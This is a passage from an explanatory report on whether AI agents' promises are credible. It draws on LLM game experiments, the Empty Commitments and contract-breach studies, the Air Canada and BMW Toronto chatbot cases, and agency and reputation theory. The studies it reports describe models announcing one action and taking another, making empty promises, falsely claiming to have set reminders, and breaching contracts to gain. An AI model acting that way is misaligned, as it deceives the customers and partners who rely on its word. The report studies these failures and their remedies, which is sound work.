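In the restaurant game, everyone receives 3 if they all order the cheap dish and 2 if they all order the expensive one. The Claude agents at first announced the cheap dish and ordered the expensive one. Later they mostly announced and ordered the expensive dish, so their payoff stayed at 2. The GPT agents did much the same in the token game, where a payoff of 5 means that nobody contributes. Of the five cases in the table, only the Claude agents in the token game became both more honest and more cooperative, and their payoff was still some way below the 7.5 that full contributions would have earned. Some other groups also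 improved in both respects. In the fishing game, the share of announcements that Claude broke fell from 95 to 41 per cent, while its average payoff rose from 0 to 1.34.

Repetition can make promises more credible by making them less generous. A retailer's agent could likewise become more credible by no longer offering refunds. The customer would be better off than with a false promise, because she could shop elsewhere, but she would gain less than the fall in broken promises suggests.

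It is also unclear whether fear of losing trust caused the change. The prompts did not say how many rounds remained, so the agents had little basis for weighing a future loss. Most of the fall came after a single round, which could also be because the agents had noticed that nobody believed their announcements. Repeating the experiment with partners unable to see each other's past conduct would help separate the two explanations.

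The researchers also mixed models in some groups. In the restaurant game, a single Llama agent, announcing first among four Claude agents, earned an average of 0.02 per round, while the Claude agents earned 2.62. Llama tended to act as though the others would do what they announced, and ordered the cheap dish while they ordered the expensive one. Its losses continued through all ten rounds, so an agent that trusts promises too much can evidently keep doing so after others repeatedly break them.

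### Promises that nothing could carry out

In both sets of games the agent could always have kept its word, but the retailer's agent may make a customer a promise it cannot keep. For example, it might tell her that it will send her £40 tomorrow when it has no access to the payment system and cannot run again until she writes. She would not get the money even if the agent never changed its mind.

*Empty Commitments* (Tang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) defines an empty commitment as a promise to act after the current exchange that nothing in the agent's tools or software can carry out. An observer can recognise one from the promise and a list of the agent's tools, before anyone has relied on it, whereas detecting a broken promise requires watching what the agent does later.

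They wrote or collected 293 requests for later action, such as a reminder to pay the rent or a call back about a bill. They then tried these on agents with five different sets of tools:

- no tools at all;
- basic tools, such as a clock and a document search;
- the basic tools and a scheduler;
- the basic tools and a memory that lasts between conversations;
- the basic tools and a way to pass work to human staff.

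When four open models of modest size had no tools and a prompt that did not describe their limits, they made empty promises in 37.2 per cent of their responses. In another 8.7 per cent, they falsely claimed to have already done something, such as setting a reminder. These failures made up 45.9 per cent of their responses in total, compared with 4.4 per cent for GPT-6.1 Sol, a far stronger model, which usually explained that it could not do what the user wanted.

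The first figure is probably too high, because human annotators disagreed with some of the automatic labels. On the least favourable reading of that disagreement, the rate would be at least 31.5 per cent. The figure for GPT-6.1 Sol has a different weakness, since the same model also did the labelling. Empty promises seem to have been rare in ordinary use. Chat logs from 2023 and 2024 contained an estimated 0.4 per 1,000 replies, because few users asked for anything to happen later.

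Adding a scheduler cut the small models' failure rate to 14.8 per cent. Excluding replies that mainly asked for more details, the models still failed to use the scheduler for 7.6 per cent of the promises that needed it. They could have kept these promises but had done nothing to make sure they would.

Tang and colleagues also compared three remedies. Describing the agent's limits in the prompt lowered the failure rate from 45.9 to 25.0 per cent when the agent had no tools, but made no difference when it had a scheduler. Firm instructions never to promise an action without arranging it cut the rate to about 5 per cent without tools. With a scheduler, these instructions helped less and led the models to refuse more reminders they could have set. Checking each reply and rewriting the faulty ones worked best, cutting the rate to about 3 per cent without tools and by 12.5 percentage points with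 a scheduler.

In the version most relevant to a firm, the agent acted as customer support for an energy company. Without tools, it failed in 30.6 per cent of responses, less often than a general assistant. But 27.3 per cent of its promises were empty because they depended on a colleague or team it could not reach, compared with 1.3 per cent for the general assistant. This kind of failure disappeared once the agent could pass work to human staff.

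Whether a promise is empty depends on whether we count the firm's ability to keep it as well as the agent's. An agent with no access to the payment system cannot send the customer £40, but the retailer can, once it learns of the promise. If the agent files a ticket, the retailer learns at once. Otherwise it may learn only when the customer complains, which is usually still soon enough for a refund. Honesty alone would not enable the agent to send the money, so better behaviour by the model would not replace the principal's power to step in.

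### Whether penalties change the agent's behaviour

The earlier model would predict a low rate of promise-keeping when agents face no consequences for breaking their word, but such a result does not show that accountability would raise the rate. Two further studies come closer by giving agents a reason to cooperate.

In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested six models on four games in which individual and collective interests conflict. The models consistently chose the selfish action when the games were played without any added mechanism. The researchers then tried four remedies: repeated play with the same partner, a public record of past conduct, a mediator that could play for those who agreed to it, and a contract that moved money between players based on their actions. Contracts and mediators worked best. Repetition was much less effective when partners varied.

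The contracts are the nearest thing here to legal liability, because a player who harms another has to pay. They are also much more reliable than a court, since payment is automatic. The payment comes from the agent that misbehaved, whereas an accountable firm pays for what its agent did and then has to do something about the agent.

*Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) examined promises in a more realistic setting. A customer and a caterer had a written contract that nobody enforced, covering payments and deliveries over eleven weeks. Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol each played both roles. The other party was a simple program that kept to the contract as long as the model did.

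The models broke the contract in 16 to 90 per cent of games, depending on the model and the side it played. The rate was highest for GPT-5.6 Sol as the customer, which met its obligations in most weeks but typically withheld the final payment once all the food had arrived. The retailer has the same incentive to default once the customer has returned the cooker. A Claude Opus 5 caterer made a similar calculation and stopped delivering when the remaining payments would no longer cover its ingredients. Making the contracts easier to keep did not reduce breaches, so difficulty was not the main cause.

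The prompt had told the models only to maximise their own gain. When the researchers also told them not to break the contract first, or that the two sides would deal with each other again, the rate fell to between 2.8 and 13.1 per cent. The models also earned less, as one would expect if much of their advantage had come from cheating.

This is the best evidence so far that what an agent is told about the consequences affects whether it keeps its promises, but it supports only part of the argument. A sentence about future dealings changed how the agent behaved, but no firm stood to lose anything or could step in. An accountable firm might add such a sentence to its agent's prompt because it feared being sued, but a firm with nothing to lose could add it too, then remove it before the last payment.

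### The missing experiment

The results at least show why a principal might matter. Suppose we replace the earlier figure of 0.7 with 0.43, the share of announcements that models kept in *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*. The promise of a refund then has a credibility of 0.43 if no firm can step in, and 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.43 = 0.94 if an accountable firm steps in nine times in ten. The 0.43 comes from games quite unlike a refund, and the 0.94 also depends on what we assume about the firm.

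No published experiment appears to have tested whether people trust an AI agent's promise more when a firm guarantees it. These studies also don't test threats, so they don't address whether accountable principals weaken them.

The restaurant game could fill much of this gap. Suppose an agent and four human diners promise each other that they will order the cheap dish. If the agent ordered the expensive dish instead, its firm would gain $3.80 and each of the other diners would lose $1.20. If the firm had to compensate them in full, it would pay $4.80 and would rather the agent kept its promise. If the diners' claims succeeded only six times in ten, the firm would expect to pay $2.88, and it would prefer to keep the promise only if breaking it also cost at least $0.92 in lost reputation.

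The experiment would need the four combinations from the earlier model, in which the firm either pays for breaches or does not, and either can or cannot change the agent's order. Before seeing the order, the diners would estimate the chance that the agent keeps its promise, and they would earn more for accurate estimates. Only half of the agents should be told about the penalty. Otherwise, a rise in promise-keeping could come from the agent reacting to its prompt, as in the catering contracts, rather than from the firm's actions.

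A test of threats would need an extra option, because ordering the expensive dish is profitable, and so announcing that order is only a warning in Schelling's sense. The agent could threaten to spend $1 of the firm's money to destroy $3 of a diner's money unless the diner handed over $2. If the firm had to pay for the damage and could block it, the diners should become more willing to refuse.

Another useful version would name a well-known firm that faces no penalty and has no control over the order. If the name raised the diners' estimates as much as a real guarantee did, they would be trusting a firm that had nothing at stake.

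## Air Canada's chatbot and the law of promises made by software

Customers have begun to bring legal claims over promises made by AI agents. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal held the airline liable for incorrect information its website's chatbot had given a passenger. Air Canada resembled the accountable retailer in the model because passengers could sue it, it had a reputation to lose, and its staff could correct the chatbot's mistakes. It still refused to compensate the passenger until the tribunal ordered it to.

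### The bereavement fare

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. The same day, Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto, and asked its chatbot about the reduced fares the airline offers after a death in the family. The chatbot replied that passengers who had already travelled could "submit your ticket for a reduced bereavement rate" within 90 days of its issue. The reply linked to another page of the website, where the airline stated that it did not give the reduction after travel.

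An employee told Moffatt by phone that the reduced fare would be about C$380 each way. Moffatt bought full-price tickets in both directions for a total of C$1,640 and applied for the reduction on 17 November. After weeks of emails, Moffatt sent the airline a screenshot of the chatbot's reply. A representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", pointed out the link, and said the airline had noted the problem so that it could update the chatbot. Air Canada offered a C$200 coupon, which Moffatt did not accept.

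Air Canada argued before the tribunal that it was not liable for information given by its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, but did not explain why. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, took the airline to be suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called this "a remarkable submission". Rivers held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website, that the airline was responsible for everything on the site, and that customers had no reason to check one part of it against another.

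### Careless words and broken contracts

Moffatt won for negligent misrepresentation, not breach of contract. The Civil Resolution Tribunal had to find that the airline owed Moffatt a duty of care, that it carelessly made a misleading statement, and that Moffatt reasonably relied on the statement and lost money as a result.

This protects fewer people than a rule that firms must keep their agents' promises. A passenger who read the chatbot's reply only after buying the tickets would have had no claim, because the reply would not have influenced the purchase. A firm that had tested its chatbot thoroughly might also escape liability for a rare error. In the retailer's case, a customer who sends back a cooker because the agent promised her £1,000 has relied on the promise, but if the agent offers a customer an unprompted £40 as goodwill, she has probably lost nothing by believing the offer.

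The difference hardly mattered to Moffatt, who got roughly what the chatbot had promised, 15 months after first asking for it. The tribunal awarded C$650.88, the gap between what the tickets cost and what they would have cost at the bereavement fare. With C$36.14 in interest and C$125 in tribunal fees, the total was C$812.02. The fares and taxes listed in the decision give damages of C$670.88, but two C$10 addition errors reduced the award by C$20.

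### Why being liable did not make the airline pay

Granting the request at once would have cost Air Canada about C$651, and losing the case cost it C$812. If liability had been its only concern, refusing was cheaper unless a refusal had more than an 80 per cent chance of ending in a lost case. The real chance was surely lower, since many passengers would have taken the coupon or given up. The model gave the same result for a firm with no reputation at stake. Press coverage of the ruling may have cost the airline more than the award did, but the staff who turned Moffatt down probably did not expect it.

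The airline's power to overrule its chatbot hurt the passenger. The chatbot offered a fare reduction and the airline's employees refused to honor it, as the model predicts when a principal can override the AI and loses too little by breaking its promise. The airline's liability for what the chatbot said let the passenger recover money, but it did not make the airline keep the promise.

One dispute cannot show how often firms keep such promises, because passengers who are paid promptly have no reason to go to a tribunal. A better test would compare how often airlines honoured their chatbots' mistaken promises before and after the ruling.

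The ruling also has limited legal weight because the tribunal's decisions do not bind other courts. The law firm Alexander Holburn's *Recent Aviation Decisions from the British Columbia Civil Resolution Tribunal* describes the tribunal as an online quasi-judicial body for certain claims of up to C$5,000. Air Canada barely argued its main point, so a company with a fuller defence might do better.

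No published decision from 2025 or 2026 appears to have followed or rejected *Moffatt* in a dispute over a similar promise. The nearest may be a 2026 German ruling that treated AI-written summaries as the company's own speech, according to *Agency Is Not a Metaphor* by the blogger shyanming. The ruling concerned misleading and defamatory statements, so it supports the tribunal's view of who is speaking but does not settle whether a firm must keep a promise.

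### How the law ties an agent's words to a firm

An older body of law, the common law of agency, determines when one person's words bind another. Rasmusen (2004) explains that a contract can bind a principal if the principal expressly authorised it or if the agent could reasonably infer that the principal had. For example, a department store that employs a general manager is bound when the manager hires clerks, even if nobody mentioned hiring.

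A third ground, *apparent authority*, depends on what the principal has led outsiders to believe. It matters most to outsiders because they cannot see what the principal has told its agent. Riedl and Desai's *AI Agents and the Law* gives the example of an employee with the title of vice-president of operations on a business card. A supplier may rely on that title and hold the company to a large contract, even if the company had privately forbidden the employee to sign it.

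*The Bot Gave Away the Store*, in the Syracuse Journal of Science & Technology Law, applies this idea to customer service. Its test is what the business led customers to believe the chatbot could do, regardless of the chatbot's instructions. On that test, Air Canada's internal policy would have mattered less than its decision to let a chatbot on its website answer questions about fares.

Apparent authority is especially useful with AI agents because their actual authority is often unclear. Kolt (2026), in *Governing AI Agents*, imagines a user who tells an agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website. The instruction leaves the agent to decide what to sell, to whom and how. A customer who had to prove that the user had approved a particular offer would rarely succeed.

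But software is not a legal agent. Desai and Riedl (2026) point out in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* that legal agency begins when two parties consent to it, and that it uses the threat of penalties to discipline agents. Software can't consent or be deterred by penalties. The British Columbia tribunal avoided this problem by treating the chatbot as part of Air Canada's website.

Legislators have avoided it too, by writing rules for automated contracts that don't require the software to be anyone's legal agent. Section 14 of the US Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model statute that nearly every state has adopted, allows a contract to arise between two "electronic agents", or between an electronic agent and a person, even if nobody reviewed what the software did. Stanford Law School's *From Fine Print to Machine Code* (2025) says it is well settled under the Act that software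 can form contracts for its users.

The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law, known as UNCITRAL, adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting in 2024. It is a template that has legal force only where a country enacts it. Under its rules, as UNCITRAL (2025) sets them out:

- A contract is not invalid merely because no person reviewed what the system did.
- The parties can agree who answers for the system's actions. Otherwise they count as the actions of whoever uses the system for that purpose.
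- That person cannot avoid this merely because the result was unexpected.

The second rule would attribute the refund promise to the retailer. The Model Law leaves it to ordinary contract law to determine what the retailer then owes.

Defendants have sometimes tried to help their case by describing their software as more than a tool. *Agentic commerce can the law of contract adapt*, by the Australian law firm Gilbert + Tobin, compares Air Canada's argument with one in *Quoine*, a Singapore case about automated trading. Air Canada wanted its chatbot treated as separate from the airline so that the airline would not be liable. The defendant in *Quoine* wanted the software treated as having knowledge of its own, so that the court could attribute that knowledge to its human user. If courts accepted such arguments whenever they suited the defendant, a firm could describe the same program as its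 representative in one case and as a separate party in another.

### Keeping the good bargains and disowning the bad

Riedl and Desai explain why the law should not allow this. If principals could accept the benefits of their agents' deals and reject the losses, other people could not rely on agents and would stop dealing with them. Businesses would then lose the main advantage of using agents, which is making far more deals than an owner could make in person.

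Suppose the retailer's agent agrees to buy kettles next month at £20 each, and the market price by then is equally likely to be £18 or £22. A retailer that could disown its agent would cancel the deal if the market price fell to £18 and insist on it if the price rose to £22. The supplier would then sell at £18 or £20, an average of £19, when it could have averaged £20 by waiting and selling at the market price. A sensible supplier would therefore refuse to deal with the agent or charge more.

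Holding a principal to its agent's promises applies Schelling's "right to be sued" to agents. Without that right, the principal can decide later, with better information, whether to treat the promise as binding.

Online commerce already has a partial substitute for the courts. Riedl and Desai note that a bank or card company can often reverse a payment (a chargeback) if the seller fails to honour a deal. The customer waiting for her £1,000 might get it back this way without suing. But buyers can also seek a chargeback when their own AI agent has bought something they did not authorise. Sellers then face a mild version of the kettle problem, because a buyer who regrets a purchase has a reason to claim that the agent made a mistake.

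### When a firm may refuse

Firms can try to disclaim responsibility in advance. Air Canada said that terms in its tariff (its published conditions of carriage) protected it. It never produced the relevant part, so the tribunal did not decide whether those terms would have protected it. UNCITRAL's rules also let the parties make their own arrangements. Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner (2026) are drafting standard terms for businesses that want to make such arrangements, in *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions*.

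However, a disclaimer that works also makes a company's promises less believable. In the earlier model, the retailer's promises were believable up to £2,000. If a disclaimer cut the retailer's chance of having to pay from 0.6 to 0.1, that limit would fall to about £890, so a customer should no longer trust the agent's promise of £1,000 for the cooker.

Mistakes that the other side should have noticed are another exception. Under an optional article of the Model Law, UNCITRAL would stop a customer from relying on an automated action if the firm could not reasonably have expected it and the customer knew, or should have known, that the firm did not expect it. Both conditions must hold. A customer who buys a £1,000 cooker for £1 would probably fail this test, but one who buys it for £500 could reasonably think it was in a sale. Moffatt had no reason to suspect an error, since airlines could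 plausibly offer refunds to people who had to fly at short notice. (Firms do not always insist on their rights here. Desai and Riedl mention a company founder who honoured the wrong prices that his software had quoted.)

Customers can also talk a chatbot into a promise. When the AI company Anthropic let its Claude model run a small shop in 2025, people persuaded it to sell goods at a loss. In the case that prompted the Syracuse Journal of Science & Technology Law article, a business cancelled an order, refunded the deposit and told the customer that a code issued by its AI was invalid. According to the article, the customer's own conduct made that case easier to resolve. Apparent authority protects people who reasonably believe that the agent can make the offer, and someone who has spent an hour getting past a chatbot's refusals will struggle to show that their belief was reasonable.

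Even an honest customer may believe an agent unreasonably, for example by trusting a job offer from a chatbot that handles parcel deliveries. A retailer can narrow its agent's apparent authority by stating clearly that a person must approve refunds above £100. Customers would then have little reason to believe the agent's promises of larger refunds, but they would know this before relying on them.

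Customers are worse off when they do not know who the principal is. A human agent who hides the principal's identity is personally liable on the contract, and one who exceeds their authority can face a claim from the other side. An AI agent has no money, so if it hides its principal, the other side may have nobody to sue. Riedl and Desai warn that a dishonest principal could use such an agent to make risky deals and then abandon the ones that turn out badly. They want developers to train agents to disclose whom they act for.

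Finally, many broken promises are too small to pursue. Moffatt paid C$125 in fees and would have lost them if the claim had failed. With the same fees and a 60 per cent chance of winning, a claim for less than about C$83 would lose money on average, even before counting the claimant's time. A £40 promise therefore depends almost entirely on the retailer's reputation. The retailer may be confident that no single customer will sue, and could save a large sum by refusing thousands of them.

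### Which firm is the principal

The tribunal never asked who had built Air Canada's chatbot. The airline gave no information about how the chatbot worked, and the passenger won without it. But companies besides the developer and the deployer often affect what an AI agent does, for example by running the model on their servers or supplying tools such as a payment system.

Cheong, Hua and colleagues argue in *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents* that the analogy with agency law fails because that law assumes one principal and one agent, while no single company controls everything an AI agent does. The person using the agent often has no contract with most of the companies involved, and when something goes wrong, it can be hard to prove whose decision caused it. The paper also argues that liability cannot deter the agent itself, which has no assets, reputation or freedom to lose.

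That last objection does not damage the argument about accountable principals, since the firm is the one that has to fear the lawsuit. The difficulty of identifying the principal is a more serious objection, though it matters less for a customer-service agent than for a personal assistant. Air Canada put the chatbot on its own website to serve its customers, so they could easily tell which firm to blame.

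Suppose instead that a shopper's AI assistant promises a seller £500 for a sofa. The shopper would get the sofa, the company offering the assistant set the limits on what it could do, and another company trained the model. UNCITRAL would look for the person with the strongest link to the action, considering among other things who deployed the system, who controlled it and who benefited. Those factors point to different people here, and a seller who cannot predict which of them it would choose will find the promise harder to trust.

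Kolt draws ideas from agency law but does not propose applying it directly to AI agents. One reason for caution is that a principal's liability for harm done by its agent often depends on how much control the principal has. Applied carelessly to AI, that rule would reward firms for controlling their agents less. In the model's terms, a retailer could escape accountability by giving up its override, and outsiders would lose the protection of both.

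Kolt suggests asking instead which firms could have prevented the harm and which have the resources to put it right, based on what each firm knew about the agent, whether it could change the agent's design or operation, and how much money it has. This would tend to place liability on firms that can override the agent and have something to lose. Those firms' backing should make an agent's promises most credible. Despite their objections, Cheong and colleagues take a similar view, that liability should fall on whoever is best placed to manage the risk. They suggest making firms that hold the relevant evidence prove they were not at fault.

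The customer mainly needs one solvent firm that cannot send her to another for compensation. The retailer, having paid her, may want to recover the money from the developer whose model generated the false promise. UNCITRAL's Model Law leaves such claims to other law, and Desai and Riedl expect AI companies' terms of service to disclaim perfect operation, as software companies' terms already do. If those terms are enforceable, the retailer bears the loss, and the developer has a financial reason to fix the model only if its customers might otherwise leave.

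## BMW Toronto's buy-back offer and the pull of reputation

A firm may keep a promise that no court would enforce if breaking it would lose the firm enough business. In 2026 a Toronto car dealership withdrew an offer its chatbot had made to a customer, then reinstated it after a news organisation got in touch. The customer never sued, and he would probably have lost if he had.

### The offer and its withdrawal

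Zack Giacomelli, a funeral director, bought a used 2021 BMW X3 from BMW Toronto in 2023. When the car needed expensive repairs, he asked the dealership online whether it would buy the car back. He received a text message from "Quinn from BMW Toronto", an AI chatbot that he assumed was an employee.

CBC News broke the story, and the motoring press retold it. Quinn offered C$27,162.79, exactly what Giacomelli still owed on his car loan. Giacomelli was happy with that but asked for a little more to see what would happen. The Autopian's *BMW Dealership Honors Terrible Deal Made By Its AI Chatbot* puts his counter-offer at C$28,000, while Jalopnik's *AI Chatbot Makes Reasonable Buy-Back Offer, Dealer Revokes It* puts it at C$28,500. Quinn replied that the figure sounded reasonable and that the team would consider it. It also suggested he come in to "lock in today at 3:30".

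Moments later a salesperson phoned to withdraw the offer. The salesperson said that Quinn was a chatbot that had made an error, and that the dealership would pay C$20,000 at most (Edelstein, 2026, *BMW Dealer Forced to Pay $5,000 Extra for Used X3*). The sales manager, Scott Shadbolt, later said an employee's miscommunication had led the chatbot to mistake the amount Giacomelli owed for the amount the dealership would pay.

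The dealership reinstated the C$27,162.79 offer after CBC News contacted it. Giacomelli accepted immediately, according to Carscoops' *He Thought He Beat A BMW Salesman On Price* (2026). So the dealership used its override twice, first to cancel its agent's promise and then to restore it.

### Why the law probably did not decide it

In *Is an AI Chatbot an OMVIC Salesperson?*, the Used Car Dealers Association of Ontario says the dealership was free to refuse because a counter-offer legally counts as a rejection. Giacomelli turned down the C$27,162.79 offer when he asked for more, and the salesperson withdrew it before he could change his mind.

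The association also doubts that a chatbot can bind a dealership, because human salespeople must register with the industry's regulator, OMVIC, and existing law has no provision for software. The claim about existing law goes too far, since Ontario's *Electronic Commerce Act, 2000* allows a valid contract to arise even if the communication is automated at one or both ends. But the argument about the counter-offer doesn't depend on Quinn being a chatbot.

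A dealers' association has an obvious interest in this conclusion, and a lawyer whom CBC consulted was more sympathetic to the customer. She thought he could reasonably believe that he had a deal, because Quinn had arranged a meeting to complete it. TC Walker Lawyers' *Contracts & Artificial Intelligence* adds that the written quote was stated to be valid until 29 May 2026, which gives him something to argue. Even so, the firm accepts that a court might find no contract, because the dealership revoked the offer within minutes. (It also mentions that a human sales consultant transmitted the quote, a detail missing from the other accounts.)

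The passenger who won his case against Air Canada had relied on its chatbot when he bought his tickets. Giacomelli had only a few minutes to rely on Quinn, and there is no sign that he spent anything.

The dealership's legal position was the same before and after CBC called, so the law does not easily explain why it changed its mind, though it may still have feared a lawsuit. UCDA says the dealership was trying to undo the bad press. This makes the case a better test of reputation than Air Canada's, where the passenger had to win a ruling before the airline paid.

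### What the reversal reveals

In the earlier model, a firm keeps a promise when doing so costs no more than the expected damages and lost business from breaking it. Keeping this one cost the dealership up to C$7,163, the difference between the two offers. If we ignore the small risk of damages, its first decision implies that it expected to lose less than about C$7,000 in business by refusing, and its second implies that it expected to lose more. The car and the promise had not changed between the two decisions, but many more people were about to hear of the refusal.

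The second estimate is less certain than the first because dealers usually buy cars for less than they can resell them for. Suppose this one would have resold for C$23,000, and Giacomelli would have kept it rather than accept C$20,000. Honouring the offer would then have cost the dealership only C$4,163 compared with making no deal, so it would have been worth doing if the expected damage to its reputation exceeded that amount.

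Alternatively, the salesperson may have been correcting a mistake without thinking about reputation. If so, we can infer little from the first decision about what the dealership stood to lose. But it still shows that a firm can break its agent's promise despite having a good reason to keep it, if the person using the override doesn't consider that reason.

### Reputation as a bond

In *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, Klein and Leffler (1981) worked out when reputation alone will make a firm keep its word. They assumed that no court enforces contracts and that managers place no value on honesty for its own sake. A firm promises high-quality goods, but customers cannot check the quality before they buy. The firm can cheat by selling poor goods at the price of good ones, but then every customer finds out and stops trusting it.

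Suppose honesty earns the firm a profit of *H* every year, and cheating earns it *C* for one year and nothing afterwards. If the yearly interest rate is *r*, the honest profits are worth *H*/*r* today and the cheating profit is worth *C*/(1 + *r*). The firm stays honest when

*H*/*r* > *C*/(1 + *r*).

At an interest rate of 5 per cent, a year of cheating would have to earn more than 21 times as much as a year of honesty to be worthwhile.

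*H* includes only profit above what the firm could earn by moving its money and equipment elsewhere. Under perfect competition there is no such profit, so a firm has nothing to lose by driving its customers away, and it cheats. Klein and Leffler conclude that customers who want a believable promise must pay somewhat more than the competitive price. They compare this premium to "protection money". Firms compete for it by spending on things that would be worthless without their good name, such as an expensive sign. This spending serves as collateral for their promises.

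Suppose a dealership makes C$200 a year of such profit from each regular customer. At 5 per cent interest, each customer is worth C$200 / 0.05 = C$4,000 to the dealership. If it breaks a promise worth C$7,163 and only the disappointed customer leaves, it saves more than it loses. If he takes one friend with him, it loses C$8,000 and would have done better to pay.

Now suppose that a news story about the refusal would drive away ten other customers, worth C$40,000 in total. If the dealership thinks there is a 2 per cent chance of a story, refusing costs it C$4,000 + 0.02 × C$40,000 = C$4,800 on average, and it still refuses. Once a reporter calls, the story is almost certain and the cost of refusing rises to about C$44,000. With these numbers, the dealership should stop refusing when the chance of a story passes about 8 per cent.

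CBC ran the story even though BMW Toronto gave in, so giving in could only improve how the story ended. Keeping the promise from the start would have cost the same C$7,163 and probably avoided the publicity.

A reputation's value as collateral also depends on whom customers blame. Klein and Leffler note that a firm selling many products puts its whole business behind each one if customers let down by one product stop buying the others. A driver who reads about Quinn might take his repairs elsewhere, even if he never intended to sell his car. But when customers cannot tell firms apart, part of the damage falls on competitors. The CBC headline quoted in Canadian Auto Dealer's *It's okay to stub your toe* (2026) named BMW, not the dealership. Other BMW dealers may have lost some goodwill over an offer they didn't make, and BMW Toronto had no reason to count their loss as its own.

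*Can High Prices Ensure Product Quality* objects that Klein and Leffler's model relies on customers knowing firms' costs. Giacomelli could not have calculated how much profit BMW Toronto had at stake. Klein and Leffler answer that customers can look for rough signs instead, such as heavy advertising, which a firm could hardly afford unless it expected profitable sales for years to come.

For reputation to keep a firm honest, the firm must also expect future business. If everyone knows when it will close, it has no reason to be honest in its last year. Customers who foresee this won't trust it that year, so it has no reputation to protect in the year before. The same reasoning applies to every earlier year, so customers never trust the firm at all. Klein and Leffler add that reputation can still work if customers know that the firm will close someday but not when.

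### A name that outlasts the staff

Kreps (1990), in *Corporate culture and economic theory*, offered an explanation of why people who make decisions for a firm need not act as if every year were the last, even though most of them will leave before the firm closes. As Itoh (2016) describes it in *A Retrospective*, the reputation belongs to the firm, which is an intangible name under which a succession of short-lived decision-makers act. Each of them has a stake in keeping that name good.

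*Kreps (1990)* (2016), a summary of the chapter, illustrates this with a simple game. A buyer decides whether to trust a seller. If she does not, neither gains anything. If she does and the seller honours her trust, each gains 1. If the seller abuses it, the seller gains 2 and she loses 1. A seller who trades only once will therefore abuse her trust, so she should not give it.

But suppose the seller has bought an established name at a price *p* and can resell it for the same price if its reputation is intact. Honouring the buyer's trust gives the seller a gain of 1. Abusing it makes the name worthless, so the seller's gain is 2 − *p*. If *p* is greater than 1, even a seller who trades only once does better by being honest. According to the summary, the weakness is that this incentive depends on expectations. If buyers expect every seller to cheat, nobody will pay for a name and sellers will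 have no reason to be honest.

Even if BMW Toronto had replaced Quinn the same afternoon, its other customers could still have held the broken promise against the dealership.

But a firm's name can back an agent's promises only if the people who can overrule the agent care about that name. A paper by Rietz and colleagues opens with a remark by the economists Holmström and Tirole, who wrote in 1989 that nobody had clarified why individuals do not "milk the firm's reputation". The salesperson who phoned Giacomelli may have had an incentive to do so. Withdrawing the offer corrected an expensive mistake for which the sales team might have had to answer, while any lost business would be spread over years and across departments. This is only a possibility, since the accounts do not describe how the dealership pays or assesses its staff, but it would explain why the dealership first decided to withdraw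 the offer.

Itoh notes that Kreps also thought firms rely on simple principles that everyone can understand and apply. Contracts cannot cover everything that might happen, and a reputation for fairness is fragile if people disagree about what was fair. Giacomelli offered such a principle when he told CBC that if companies replace employees with AI, "they need to be honouring what that AI says". Readers could grasp that at once, whereas the dealership's best defence required explaining counter-offers.

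Reputation can therefore protect promises that contract law does not. But the public judges more crudely than a court, so a firm can face pressure to honour an honest mistake that the law would let it correct.

The dealership also blamed the software in its defence. That excuse would probably work better for dropping a threat than for breaking a promise, because the target of a threat is glad to see it withdrawn. Accepting the excuse would have cost Giacomelli C$7,000, so he complained.

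### Breaches that nobody sees

Giacomelli had an exact figure in writing, and he gave CBC the messages to prove it. If Quinn had promised him "the best price we can manage" and the dealership had then offered C$20,000, he might have suspected that it could do better, but he would have had no proof to show a reporter.

In their model, Klein and Leffler assume that every customer learns of a breach. They acknowledge that when the news spreads less widely, cheating becomes more profitable, and customers have to pay a higher price to keep the firm honest. In the dealership calculation, whether the dealership kept its promise depended on the chance of a news story.

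We know about this dispute only because CBC reported it. Other customers may have received similar calls and given up, and nobody appears to have counted them.

### Fewer promises for agents to make

Afterwards, Shadbolt told CBC that BMW Toronto's agent, Quinn, was only supposed to relay offers made by people, and that in future only human employees would present buy-back offers. Carscoops reports that the dealership will also tell customers when they are dealing with AI.

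Canadian Auto Dealer gave other dealers similar advice, recommending that "authority must match risk". In its view, an AI system can answer routine questions or book appointments with little oversight, but should not make a binding purchase offer or approve credit without defined controls and human approval.

We should expect this of a firm that has to honour its agent's mistakes. Suppose that letting an agent make an offer saves the dealership C$30 in staff time, and that a typical mistake costs it C$7,163. Using the agent saves money only if fewer than about one offer in 240 is wrong. If the dealership could disown mistakes for free, it could leave the agent in charge however often it was wrong. If each mistake cost only C$40, the agent could be wrong nearly three times in four and still save the dealership money. Accountable firms are therefore likely to let agents handle small promises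 and leave large ones to people.

Restricting an agent to protect a firm's reputation may be a mistake when the agent is more accurate than the staff. Canadian Auto Dealer points out that human buyers also overpay for cars, and the confusion here began with an employee. But a chatbot's mistake makes a better news story than an auction buyer's, so a firm worried about its reputation may restrict its agents more than their error rate justifies.

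This caution gives customers more reason to believe whatever the agent is still allowed to promise, but they have to wait for a person before they can rely on anything large. Telling customers that they are talking to AI makes them less likely to mistake a chatbot's estimate for a firm offer. But if it also leads them to expect companies to correct their chatbots, withdrawing an offer will do less damage to a company's reputation, and the company will have less reason to keep its agent's word.

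## Survey experiments on automated nuclear threats

The Air Canada and BMW Toronto cases involved promises, and the closest evidence on threats comes from research on nuclear weapons. In *Delegating Destruction*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) surveyed the British public and members of parliament (MPs) about an imagined Russian nuclear threat. In one version, President Vladimir Putin would decide whether to launch; in another, a computer would launch automatically. If a principal's power to step in weakens a threat, people should find the automatic version more believable.

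### Why a leader might give up control

A state that fires a nuclear weapon at a nuclear-armed rival risks its own destruction. Threatening to do so is a threat in Schelling's narrow sense, because the state would regret carrying it out. Schwartz and Horowitz discuss historical work by Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann, who found little evidence that nuclear weapons help states do more than defend themselves, because other threats to use them are hard to believe.

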